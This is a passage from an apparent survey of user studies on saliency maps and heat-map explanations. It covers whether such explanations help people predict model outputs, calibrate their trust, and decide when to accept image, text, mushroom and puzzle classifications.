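Output prediction tasks test whether people can use what they have seen to predict a model's output. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether an image network would report a cat, or a horse, in each of 14 photographs (*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*). Participants earned 50 pence for each correct answer.

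For each photograph they had to judge, participants could study 12 similar ones with the network's results. The network had correctly detected the animal in six, missed it in three, and detected one that wasn't there in the other three. Half the participants also saw heat maps of these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a heat map of the photograph being judged, so participants had to apply what they had learned to a new image.

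People who saw heat maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't (*p* = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, that is about 8.5 correct answers instead of 7.7. The heat maps did not change how confident people were. Half the participants also saw the network's numerical scores for each example, but these made no significant difference to accuracy.

The paper gives two sets of figures for photographs that the network got wrong. Those in the results section cover all participants, while those in the conclusion apparently cover only the half who saw heat maps. The figures for the other half can be calculated from these two sets, and "about" marks them in this table.

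| What the network did | Photographs | Correct predictions with heat maps | Correct predictions without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 6 | About 80% | About 79% |
| Missed the animal | 4 | 43.8% | About 30% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 4 | 49.2% | About 45% |

On this reading, about three quarters of the gain came from the four photographs in which the network missed the animal. That gain would be useful, because users most need to anticipate a model's failures. But with only four photographs, one or two unusual ones could account for the result. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution against comparing the types of error, partly because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks.

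Even with heat maps, people were slightly worse than chance at predicting the network's mistakes. Across both groups, they expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, although it had been right in only half of the examples they were shown. It was right on 42.9% of the test photographs, because the researchers had included many errors. Someone who always answered that the network would report the animal would have scored 10 out of 14, or 71%. Participants couldn't have known this, but their lower scores show how poorly they understood the network.

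The heat maps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants named two or three features they thought the network responded to. The researchers sorted these into features a heat map could mark on or near the animal, such as ears, and general properties of the picture, such as blur, lighting or background. The first kind made up 83.9% of the features people named after seeing heat maps and 54.6% of those they named without them. For horses, people who had seen the maps mentioned legs, tail, belly and outline more often, and background and colour less often.

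People had clearly looked at what the maps marked. It is unclear whether they had identified the features the network really used, because the researchers counted "legs" as a feature that a map could mark whether or not the network relied on legs. The shift might even have done some harm. A network can be sensitive to contrast or brightness, but a heat map can't mark these in any one place because they are properties of the whole picture. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that users who concentrate on the coloured parts will think too little about such properties.

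Their own train example shows how much users still have to guess. In a photograph of a real train, the map marked the rails. In another photograph, where the network had wrongly reported a train, the map marked lines that looked like rails. A user could reasonably suspect that the network recognises trains partly by their tracks. But neither map shows how far the score falls without tracks, or whether a clear view of the engine makes up for it, and the user would need to know both to predict the network's answer for a train in a museum.

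### How accurate does the map have to be?

The small gain might mean that the heat maps were unfaithful, or that people cannot make much use of faithful ones. It is hard to tell which without a correct map for comparison. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by inventing the AI, so that they knew what the correct map was.

Their participants saw line graphs 200 points long, which a supposed AI had sorted into two classes. Each line was a random wiggle with a 30-point feature added somewhere along it, a peak in class A or a valley in class B. The wiggle had peaks and valleys of its own, so people could not easily pick out the added feature by eye. The AI's answer always matched the feature, so the correct heat map coloured exactly those 30 points.

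The researchers made worse maps by sliding the coloured region sideways until it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature. At 70%, for example, the colour covered 21 points of the feature and nine points of ordinary wiggle beside it. The maps otherwise looked alike. Each of the 200 participants saw maps of only one quality. They guessed the AI's answer for 20 practice graphs, seeing the AI's actual answer after each guess, and then for 20 test graphs without feedback. At the end they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

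| Overlap with the true region | AI's answers predicted correctly | People who described the pattern correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than with perfect maps (100% overlap). The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because accuracy may have dropped by almost 15 percentage points or not at all. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more.

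Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler explanation fits the figures equally well. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points at the first step and 8.1 at the second, which looks like a steady decline, then stopped falling because it had almost reached the level of guessing. In an easier task, the step from 70% to 55% might have reduced accuracy as much as the others did.

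Of the 51 people who saw perfect heat maps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test answers, while many others stayed near 50%. The map showed them where to look, but they still had to notice that a peak there meant one class and a valley the other. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heat map when asked what the AI used, for instance by writing that it concentrated on the hot areas. They mistook the heat map for the explanation and didn't consider the line underneath it.

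People who predicted the AI's answers well did not always describe correctly how it worked. Of the 23 people who did well with perfect maps, 12 described the peaks and valleys, nine described some other pattern and two reported none. Some may have learned to respond to the shape under the colour but found it hard to describe in a sentence or two. The gap still matters in practice, because users often have to explain to others why they should believe a model's answer.

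Baer and colleagues did not ask people directly whether they noticed that the maps were wrong, but participants' ratings suggest that some may have. With perfect maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%. More than a third still claimed to understand an AI whose answers their group could barely predict. With perfect maps, people who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43. This relationship was mostly absent in the other groups.

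The practice feedback could not have helped people much with spotting faulty maps. They could see from it when a guess was wrong, but not whether the error came from the map or from their own theory of the AI. Because they saw faulty maps from the first practice graph, many may never have worked out the pattern. Only the group with perfect maps did clearly better than guessing during practice, by about the seventh graph. The experiment therefore shows that faulty maps make a model hard to learn, but not how someone who already knows the model would react to an occasional bad map.

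A developer also can't convert these percentages into a standard for real heat maps. Every faulty map here had a single region in slightly the wrong place, whereas a real map may leave out a region or colour several irrelevant ones. Because all four groups saw maps, the results don't show whether a map with 70% overlap is better or worse than no map.

### Better scores for the map, worse guesses from the user

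Developers often choose a scoring method by comparing mathematical measures of quality or by asking users which they like. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested whether either approach leads to the method that helps people most. Their participants were graduates in information or communication technology, about half of whom had no experience with heat maps. The paper reports a final sample of 168 people, but its analyses use 166.

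Each person saw heat maps from one method (Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME). For each of 12 kinds of object, they looked at three photographs with heat maps. They then estimated what share of all photographs of that kind of object an image network classified correctly, and predicted which of six further photographs it would get right.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
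| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical measures on which the method came first, of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Estimates were significantly closer to the network's actual accuracy with Grad-CAM than with either of the other methods. Grad-CAM's advantage in predictions about single photographs was significant only against LIME. The differences were small, and people using Grad-CAM still misjudged the network's accuracy by 18 points on average and got more than one prediction in three wrong.

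Ratings would not have shown even this much, because the three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the maps, how much they trusted them or how much they trusted the network. Satisfaction was high, at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

A developer who chose a method by the seven mathematical measures would have passed over the one that helped users most. One of these measures blacks out the highest-scoring pixels and records how far the network's confidence falls. Guided backpropagation came first on four of the seven, although it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' parameter test.

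Kares and colleagues also checked within each group whether people did better when their maps had better scores. With Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, people estimated accuracy more closely when more of the colour fell inside a box around the object. But with Grad-CAM and LIME, estimates were closer when the maps were less stable under small changes to the photograph, even though lower stability counts as a worse score. These results are weak evidence because there were only 12 kinds of object. If the network's accuracy was easier to guess for large, centred objects, for example, the maps of those objects would appear to help.

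The study had no group without heat maps, so Grad-CAM may have helped people or only confused them less than the other methods did. Earlier research doesn't settle the question. According to Kares and colleagues, Colin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM improved people's predictions for only one of three classifiers. Baer and colleagues caution that in all such comparisons, the methods produce pictures that differ in sharpness and complexity as well as correctness, so any of these could explain a difference in people's performance.

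People can reliably tell from a heat map which parts of the input it marks, and roughly which it marks most strongly. If the map is faithful, this tells them which parts the model used. To work out why a part mattered, or how the model will answer the next input, they rely on what they know about language or animals. Their guesses are often wrong, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

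## Random, faulty and meaningless heat maps: does trust follow their quality?

A heat map can help users calibrate their trust only if they respond to what it marks. If a model estimates someone's age and the map marks the wall behind them, users ought to doubt the answer more than if it marks the face. Experimenters test this by giving some people a good map and others a bad one for the same model. In two such experiments, bad maps did not significantly lower trust, and in one of them random highlighting raised it. In two others, bad maps lowered trust, at least under some conditions.

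### Random words that raised trust

In Lai and Tan's 2018 experiment on hotel reviews, 80 online workers used each version of the display. Each worker judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer. The heat map shaded in blue the ten words with the largest weights, regardless of which label they supported.

Lai and Tan tested whether people were responding to the particular words or just to the highlighting by showing another group the predicted label with the same number of random words highlighted. This group followed 73.4% of the predictions (the study's measure of trust), compared with 78.7% for the group with the real heat map (*p* < 0.001). Both groups followed significantly more predictions than people shown the label alone.

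People who saw only the label decided correctly 61.9% of the time. If they followed right predictions at least as often as wrong ones, as Lai and Tan report, they followed at most about 66% of all predictions. The real heat map therefore raised that share by at least about 13 percentage points, and highlighting random words was enough to produce over half of that increase.

The real map raised trust about as much as a statement that the model was approximately 87% accurate. Participants' final accuracy was also similar, at 72.5% with the map and 74.6% with the statement. But when Lai and Tan falsely told another group that the model's accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin flip, people still followed the model more than they did with no statement. This effect largely disappeared when the display added that the model was correct 5 out of 10 times. People seem to have taken almost any extra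 detail as a reason to follow the model unless the wording made its meaning clear.

People followed predictions more often with the real map than with random words highlighted, so the map's quality had some effect. With the real map, they followed about 79% of the right predictions and about 74% of the wrong ones, by the published figures, but this difference was not significant. With random words, the corresponding difference was significant (*p* = 0.015). These results give no support to the idea that the real map improved calibration, though they hardly show that random highlighting is useful.

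Participants also had little chance of noticing that the highlighting was random. Without help they could not tell fake reviews from genuine ones, so they had no reason to think "pool" was a worse clue than "Chicago". Some learned a pattern from the practice examples. One person, who saw highlighted words without the predicted label, remembered that a deceptive example had many instances of "my" and looked for more. Lai and Tan suspect that the highlighting might not have helped without those examples.

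### Heat maps that missed the face

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, chose a task that people and models can both do moderately well. They asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs, with about 83 workers for each version of the display and ten guesses each. Most versions showed a neural network's guess, and three of these added a heat map:

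- The sound map showed integrated gradients for the network that made the guess. It mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face, and the areas around the mouth and nose.
- The spurious map came from a second network. The researchers had trained it on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age, so its maps often marked the background as well as the face.
- The random map consisted of blobs near the edge of the photograph and had nothing to do with either the person or a network.

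All three maps accompanied guesses from the same network. Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance in years between the participant's guess and the network's, so a smaller distance meant more trust. The third column below shows how each map changed that distance compared with showing the network's guess alone, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| What participants saw | Average error in years | Change in distance from the network's guess | Rating of the map, out of 7 |
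|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | | |
| Network's guess | 8.4 | | |
| Guess and sound map | 8.0 | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) | 5.37 |
| Guess and spurious map | 8.5 | +0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | +0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) | 4.71 |

The network's guess made people more accurate, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. Introducing the network as a fallible teammate called Pat, without any map, gave the same average error as the sound map. The faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust either, even when the network's guess was inaccurate.

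The ratings in the last column answer a double question, about how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, and do not measure trust. Even so, 4.71 is a high score for blobs that miss the face. Some participants noticed the fault. One wrote that the network had done a poor job of recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

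These results do not rule out an effect of map quality on trust. People moved slightly closer to the network's guess with the sound map and slightly further away with the faulty ones, as would be expected if they paid some attention to the map. For the random map, the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 1.5 years in the distance from the network's guess, which Chu and colleagues put at 3.7 years in their statistical model. The study could therefore have missed a fairly large loss of trust.

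Chu and colleagues had also told participants how accurate the network was, which might have reassured them despite a bad map. To test this, the researchers withheld the accuracy from two more groups, one shown spurious maps and the other random maps. Trust still did not fall significantly.

It would not necessarily have been better if trust had followed the quality of the maps. The network's guesses were equally good whichever map came with them, so participants who ignored the random blobs lost nothing. The experiment tests whether a map can serve as a warning. Such a warning matters when a network relies on the background, because its guesses may then fail on photographs taken somewhere else.

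### Cats, dogs and patches of grass

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) used a task that anyone can do. In a laboratory, 60 students looked at 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels that supposedly came from a classifier. The researchers had chosen the labels so that 95% were right for half the students and 70% for the other half.

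A third of the students saw no explanation. The others saw photographs with red boxes the researchers had drawn by hand as a simpler substitute for a heat map. "Strong" explanations marked features such as eyes, ears and paws, while "weak" ones marked background or nondescript patches of fur. Fourteen people had rated the explanations beforehand, and the researchers revised or dropped any with less than 80% of its ratings in the intended category.

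Nourani and colleagues showed the students 50 new photographs, without labels or boxes, and asked whether the classifier would get each one right. The students then estimated the classifier's accuracy as a percentage. The researchers didn't ask them to rate their trust. Students who had seen weak explanations expected significantly fewer correct answers than those who had seen strong ones (*p* < 0.01) or none (*p* < 0.001). Their percentage estimates were also significantly lower than those of students who had seen none (*p* < 0.05). Strong explanations didn't raise either measure above the level with no explanation.

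The boxes clearly affected trust here, but they made it less well calibrated. The students could see whether each of the 40 labels was right, and those who saw no boxes judged the classifier's accuracy fairly well. Weak boxes led people to underestimate the accuracy, even though they had just seen how the classifier performed. It was still reasonable for them to expect more mistakes on new photographs, because a classifier that recognises dogs by the grass might well fail on a dog indoors.

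Nourani and colleagues point out that an explanation can be meaningless to people and still be faithful. If a network really uses the grass, a box around the grass is correct. Their experiment had no real network, so it can only show how people respond to a model that seems to use the wrong part of the image, not how they respond to unfaithful maps as such.

### Untruthful highlights on offensive tweets

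Papenmeier's master's thesis, *Trust in automated decision making* (2019), tested unfaithful explanations directly. Online participants played a moderator who had to keep offensive tweets away from teenagers. They judged 15 tweets alone, then again with a classifier's label. Of 327 participants, 286 completed the study and passed an attention check, leaving 30 to 38 in each of nine groups.

The groups differed in the accuracy of the classifier (97%, 76% or 3%) and in what it highlighted. Papenmeier built the 3% classifier by training it on reversed labels. Truthful highlights marked four words that had pushed the classifier towards its label, random highlights marked any four words, and a third version marked none. Participants then filled in a trust questionnaire with five-point answers. These are the average scores:

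| Classifier's accuracy | Truthful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.68 | 2.68 | 3.00 |
| 76% | 2.63 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| 3% | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.02 |

Random highlights lowered trust compared with truthful ones only for the 76% classifier. The gap of 0.42 is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so many groups compared. Papenmeier suggests that three or four mistakes in 15 tweets made people doubtful, and that nonsensical highlights increased their doubts. The 97% classifier often made no mistakes in the tweets a participant saw, while the 3% classifier had already lost participants' trust.

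The random highlights carried some information. Tweets averaged 14 or 15 words, so four random words often included one that mattered. When Papenmeier fed only those four words to the 76% classifier, the classifier gave its original label for 64% of the tweets in the study, compared with 100% for the truthful words.

More troublingly, the truthful highlights hid a real difference in reliability that people could detect from the labels alone. Without highlights, people trusted the 97% classifier significantly more than the 76% one. With truthful highlights, the trust scores were 2.68 and 2.63, and the difference was no longer significant. Papenmeier's explanation is that good highlights made the weaker classifier more persuasive, while any highlights gave users of the stronger one something to question.

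People's behaviour didn't match their questionnaires. For the 76% classifier, the thesis reports how often people changed their first judgement to agree with it:

| First judgement | Truthful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the classifier was right | 31% | 21% | 30% |
| Right, and the classifier was wrong | 12% | 11% | 9% |

Random highlights may have made people less willing to accept good advice, though with groups of about 30 this could be chance. They did not protect people from bad advice. For the 97% classifier, people switched to a wrong label in 36% of the possible cases with truthful highlights and 6% without any, the opposite of what one would expect from the questionnaire. But the classifier made so few mistakes that these percentages represent only four switches and one, respectively.

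### Why do the results conflict?

"Bad maps lower trust" can mean that people trust the model less than they would with a good map, or less than they would with no map. The table separates the two comparisons.

| Experiment | Could people judge the answer themselves? | Could they see the fault? | Measure of trust | Trust with a bad map compared with a good one | Trust with a bad map compared with none |
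|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan | Hardly | Hardly | Predictions followed | Lower | Higher |
| Chu and colleagues | Roughly | Yes | Distance from the network's guess | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Nourani and colleagues | Easily | Yes | Expected accuracy on new photographs | Lower | Lower |
| Papenmeier, 76% classifier | Mostly | Often | Questionnaire | Lower | Lower |

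The experiments mostly agree that people trust a model less with a bad heat map than with a good one. Lai and Tan's participants also trusted the model less with random words than with the real heat map. Only Chu and colleagues found no significant difference, and their estimates leaned the same way. The experiments disagree mainly about whether a bad map is worse than no map.

People's knowledge of the task could explain this. Someone who can recognise an offensive tweet also knows which of its words are offensive, and can see that highlighting "the" makes no sense. With fake reviews, people who can't spot the fake can't judge the highlighted words either, and may take them as a sign that the prediction has some basis. But everyone can see where a face is, and Chu and colleagues' participants still did not clearly lose trust when the heat map missed it. In the fake-news study, people judged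 headlines only moderately well, yet those who saw the keyword heat map agreed with the assistant less. None of these experiments varied people's knowledge while keeping the task and maps the same, so this explanation is still conjecture.

The evidence that the measure matters is better, because Papenmeier used two measures on the same people. Random highlights lowered questionnaire scores for the 76% classifier without reducing how often people followed its mistakes. Similarly, Chu and colleagues found somewhat lower ratings for the random map and little change in people's guesses. People may recognise a poor explanation when asked about it but still use an answer that sounds right. This can't explain every result, because the drop in the fake-news study was in behaviour. Nourani and colleagues measured expectations, and their students never had to decide whether to rely on the classifier.

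Attention may also matter. Nourani and colleagues asked students to rate the explanation for each of the 40 photographs, which made the faults hard to overlook. Chu and colleagues told people to consider the map but asked for a rating only at the end. Papenmeier suggests that people may follow a classifier without much thought and reflect on it only at the questionnaire. She bases this on an older experiment at a photocopier, in which people granted a request as often for an empty reason as for an informative one, but only when they were not paying attention. Nobody measured attention in these heat map studies, so this too is a guess.

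Evidence about the model's accuracy may outweigh the map. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Vaughan and Wallach varied the accuracy they stated and the accuracy people observed. According to Chu and colleagues' summary, a high stated accuracy can greatly increase trust, but trust falls if people then see the model do badly. In Papenmeier's study, too, the classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did. Chu and colleagues' participants may have forgiven a strange map because the predicted ages looked plausible. But the students who watched 40 cat and dog labels had much clearer evidence of accuracy, and the weak boxes still lowered their estimates of it.

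Sample size adds to the uncertainty. Nourani and colleagues had only about ten students for each combination of accuracy and explanation. Chu and colleagues had larger groups but still could not rule out a substantial effect.

### Higher ratings for less accurate networks

In all four experiments, the researchers knew whether the model's answers were right. Studies that collect only ratings lack this information. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports a ratings-only study of 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. They rated gradient heat maps for 20 images, ten of clothing and ten small photographs of objects and animals. For each image they saw maps from three networks.

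The first network was trained normally. The second was trained adversarially, on images with small changes designed to cause mistakes, so that it learned to resist them. The third was also trained adversarially and had a filter that smooths the network's internal signals. Students rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification."

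| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy on clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy on small photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on altered clothing images | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| Accuracy on altered small photographs | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |

The students gave the lowest ratings to maps from the network that was most accurate on normal images, often describing them as too noisy. When they saw all three networks' maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand. Someone who expects deliberate attacks would have good reason to prefer the second or third network, but the students judged individual maps without knowing which network had produced them.

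The ratings also seem to have little to do with faithfulness. Bhusal and colleagues measured it with a pixel-removal test, in which a higher score means a more faithful map. The three networks' gradient maps scored 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23 on the clothing images, and 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 on the small photographs. These differences are too small to account for a rise of more than a point in trust, and the students' comments suggest they preferred maps that looked cleaner and fitted the object.

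The study supports its claim that people find the smoothed maps more trustworthy, but it can't show that they trust the right answers. A rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, and an average rating doesn't show whether people rated right answers higher than wrong ones.

Suppose a network gets 16 of 20 images right. One group of users gives an average trust rating of 3.3 to the right answers and 2.3 to the wrong ones. Another group gives 2.9 to the right answers and 3.9 to the wrong ones. Both groups average 3.1 overall, although the second group trusts the network more when it is wrong.

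## When to accept the model's answer: image labels, mushrooms and puzzles

Some experimenters avoid this problem with average ratings by showing participants the model's answer to one case at a time, with or without an explanation, and recording whether they follow or overrule it. Doctors face the same choice with scans and skin lesions, but the participants in these studies were mostly students and members of the public, who judged photographs, mushrooms, puzzles, and loan or job applications.

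### Checking the labels on photographs

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 online participants photographs, each with the label an image network had chosen, such as "lorikeet", and the network's confidence in it. Participants said whether the label was right. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories of animals and objects, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds.

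Before each question, everyone read a short definition of the label and saw three typical photographs of it. Some participants got no further help, while others also saw one of these:

- a Grad-CAM heat map;
- a heat map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest score;
- a map from an object detector, which marks the most prominent object without using the network at all;
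- three similar examples, meaning the training photographs with the same label that were closest to the new photograph in the network's internal representation.

| Help in addition to the confidence score | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Object detector | 72.06% | 61.67% |
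| Three similar examples | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM made no significant difference on ImageNet or dog breeds. People with similar examples did significantly better on ImageNet than people with Grad-CAM or the object detector. On dog breeds, people with similar examples or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than people with only the confidence score.

These averages come from an unusually difficult mix of photographs. The network had labeled a third of them correctly and made an ordinary mistake on another third. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the network choose a wrong label. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any of the groups judging photographs of dogs.

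Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how well people would judge labels on unaltered photographs in their usual proportions, where most labels are right. For comparison, they scored a program that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is above a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, this program scored 80.79%, people shown only the confidence score 84.79%, and people shown the best heat map 88.77%.

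A gain of four points makes heat maps look much better than the table does. Part of the gain may come from people being more willing to accept labels, which helps when most labels are right and hurts when most are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that people with explanations tended to accept more labels. The exception was the object detector's group, which rejected more labels than the others and still scored about six points above the program. The detector's map contains no information about the network, so people may have benefited from having the main object pointed out, whether or not the map explained the label.

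### Why similar examples misled people about dogs

Similar examples help people reject a wrong label when they can see that the new photograph doesn't match the examples. The network labelled one ImageNet photograph of a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The examples showed lorikeets, which have a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, so a user could reject the label without knowing either bird. Examples also helped people accept labels that were right but uncertain. Close-up photographs of African hunting dogs, for instance, made a partly hidden one easier to recognise. A heat map usually marked only the main object, whether the label was right or wrong.

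For dogs, the wrong label was often a breed that looked almost the same as the right one. If the network mistakes one large black-and-tan breed for another, the three closest examples will also be large black-and-tan dogs, and someone who doesn't know the breeds will take the resemblance as confirmation. Heat maps were no better, because they marked a broad area of the body rather than the detail that distinguishes the breeds.

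But harder categories alone did not reverse the benefit of similar examples. On unaltered dog photographs in their usual proportions, people with similar examples scored 82.88% and were the only group to beat the automatic program, which scored 81.14%. The reversal came from the adversarial images, where any extra help tended to make people agree with the wrong label. Overall, people with similar examples scored 4.5 points lower than people shown the confidence score. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered photographs, the gap on the altered third must have been about 13.5 points. The result is a reason to be wary of examples when images may have been deliberately altered and users know little about the task, but not a general reason to avoid them.

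Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar examples were right 76.67% of the time, compared with 68.00% for the five who saw Grad-CAM. Nguyen and colleagues call the difference substantial, but with 330 decisions in total it is a little under two standard errors, so it could be chance.

The study also found at most a weak correlation between how well the heat map overlapped the object and whether people decided correctly. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for extremal perturbation on both sets, correlations with this measure and two similar ones were all between −0.12 and 0.07. A developer who picks the map that best covers the object therefore has little reason to expect users to make better decisions.

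### Picking mushrooms with an app

The most favourable results come from a team in Linz, Austria, who studied people deciding which mushrooms to pick. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) asked 410 people online to imagine collecting mushrooms for a stew with the help of an app called Forestly. The team's project overview, *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, describes what they saw.

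For each photograph, the Forestly app listed the most likely species, the probability of each, whether each was edible, and an overall edibility score. One version added visual explanations: a Grad-CAM heat map and the most similar photographs of known mushrooms. Both versions showed probabilities, so any benefit of the explanations was beyond what the probabilities provided. The researchers chose species that are easily confused with others and included both right and wrong predictions. They also gave half the participants a short lesson on how the AI worked.

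Participants judged whether each mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it. The researchers asked both questions because someone might believe a mushroom is edible and still not risk eating it. After each mushroom, participants rated how much they trusted the app.

The overview treats correct decisions as the sign of appropriate trust. This is better than counting how often users agree with the model, but it gives every mistake the same weight. Leaving an edible mushroom in the forest means a smaller meal, while eating about 30 grams of death cap can kill. Someone who sensibly refuses every doubtful mushroom might therefore get a low score.

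People who saw the explanations made significantly more correct decisions, and their trust was more appropriate. Neither the lesson nor people's prior knowledge of mushrooms or AI had a significant effect. The overview lets readers plot the data but does not state how large the gain was, so it is hard to compare with the few points that Nguyen and colleagues found.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team repeated the experiment at an art festival. Visitors walked through an artificial indoor forest with a tablet, found ten model mushrooms and scanned them. The 328 visitors in the analysis again made better decisions about edibility and picking when they had the explanations. Few results in this field have been repeated in such a different setting. This time, however, the explanations had no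 significant effect on measures of trust or acceptance.

Neither experiment could separate the effect of the heat map from that of the similar photographs, though most festival visitors who had seen the explanations said they had looked mainly at the photographs. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested the explanations separately on 501 people. One group saw a Grad-CAM heat map, another saw similar photographs, a third saw a map linked to named visual concepts, and a control group saw no explanation.

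Similar photographs improved decisions the most. Humer and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM may be less useful to ordinary users than people expect. The earlier success of the combined display is therefore weak evidence that heat maps help.

The experiment also tested whether an explanation can act as a warning. The researchers had sorted the explanations beforehand into reassuring ones, which seemed to fit the prediction, and concerning ones, such as a heat map that marked the background. Explanations seemed to help most when they were reassuring about a right prediction or concerning about a wrong one. The overview lists similar photographs and concepts, but not Grad-CAM, as particularly effective in these cases.

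The benefit of an explanation then depends on how often its tone matches the truth. Suppose a matching explanation raises the share of correct decisions by 10 percentage points and a mismatched one lowers it by 10. If seven explanations in ten match, the average gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points, and if five in ten match, there is no gain. The researchers selected the mushrooms by hand to include both kinds of explanation, so the mix in a real forest could be more or less favourable.

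Similar photographs may also help because they show what a species looks like, as a field guide would, and people can use them to identify the mushroom themselves. This benefit has little to do with explaining the model, and heat maps don't offer it because they add nothing to what a user knows about mushrooms.

### Puzzles: the answer first, then the explanation

In all these experiments, people saw the model's answer and its explanation together. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, in which a grid of shapes follows hidden rules and the solver chooses the missing panel from eight options. Students earned money for each correct answer.

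Students first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, and finally saw an explanation and could change their answer again. At each stage they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In one half of the experiment, the explanation was an occlusion heat map from a network trained on such puzzles. In the other half, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied both the answers and the written rationales.

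| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. Both increases were statistically significant, although the rise in confidence was only 0.2 points. The table combines both kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show how much of that rise came from the heat map. Some of it might also have come from having a third chance to think, since no group got that chance without an explanation.

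The explanations did not help students tell right answers from wrong ones either. The published percentages correspond to 98 trials in which the AI was wrong and 108 in which it was right. When it was wrong, students chose the correct panel in 33 trials before the explanation and 33 after it. When it was right, correct choices fell from 70 to 67. With 27 students, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

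An occlusion map is poorly suited to these puzzles because the solution depends on a relation between panels, such as one more triangle in each column. The map uses colour to show which shapes affected the network's answer, but it can't show how the panels are related.

Cohen and colleagues then compared several kinds of help in a larger experiment. They divided 100 students into five groups and gave each student ten puzzles. One group worked without an AI and solved 24.6% of its puzzles. Each of the other four saw an AI's answers, either alone or with a heat map, a written rationale or the probability of each option. The researchers chose these groups' puzzles so that the AI was right on six of the ten. These groups solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. A student who copied every AI answer would have scored 60%, so even the best group gained almost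 nothing from its own judgement.

### Would a confidence score do better?

A confidence score is much simpler than a heat map and addresses the user's question more directly, because it estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Two studies have compared confidence scores with feature-based explanations. Both used tables of personal data and showed attribution scores for entries such as income, so they did not test heat maps over images or text.

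In an income-prediction experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020), a confidence score affected when people followed the model, but a bar chart of attribution scores did not. Most of the change came from cases with confidence above 80%. The score also affected people's decisions when they had to choose whether to hand a case to the model before seeing its prediction, so they could not have been following a prediction because it sounded plausible.

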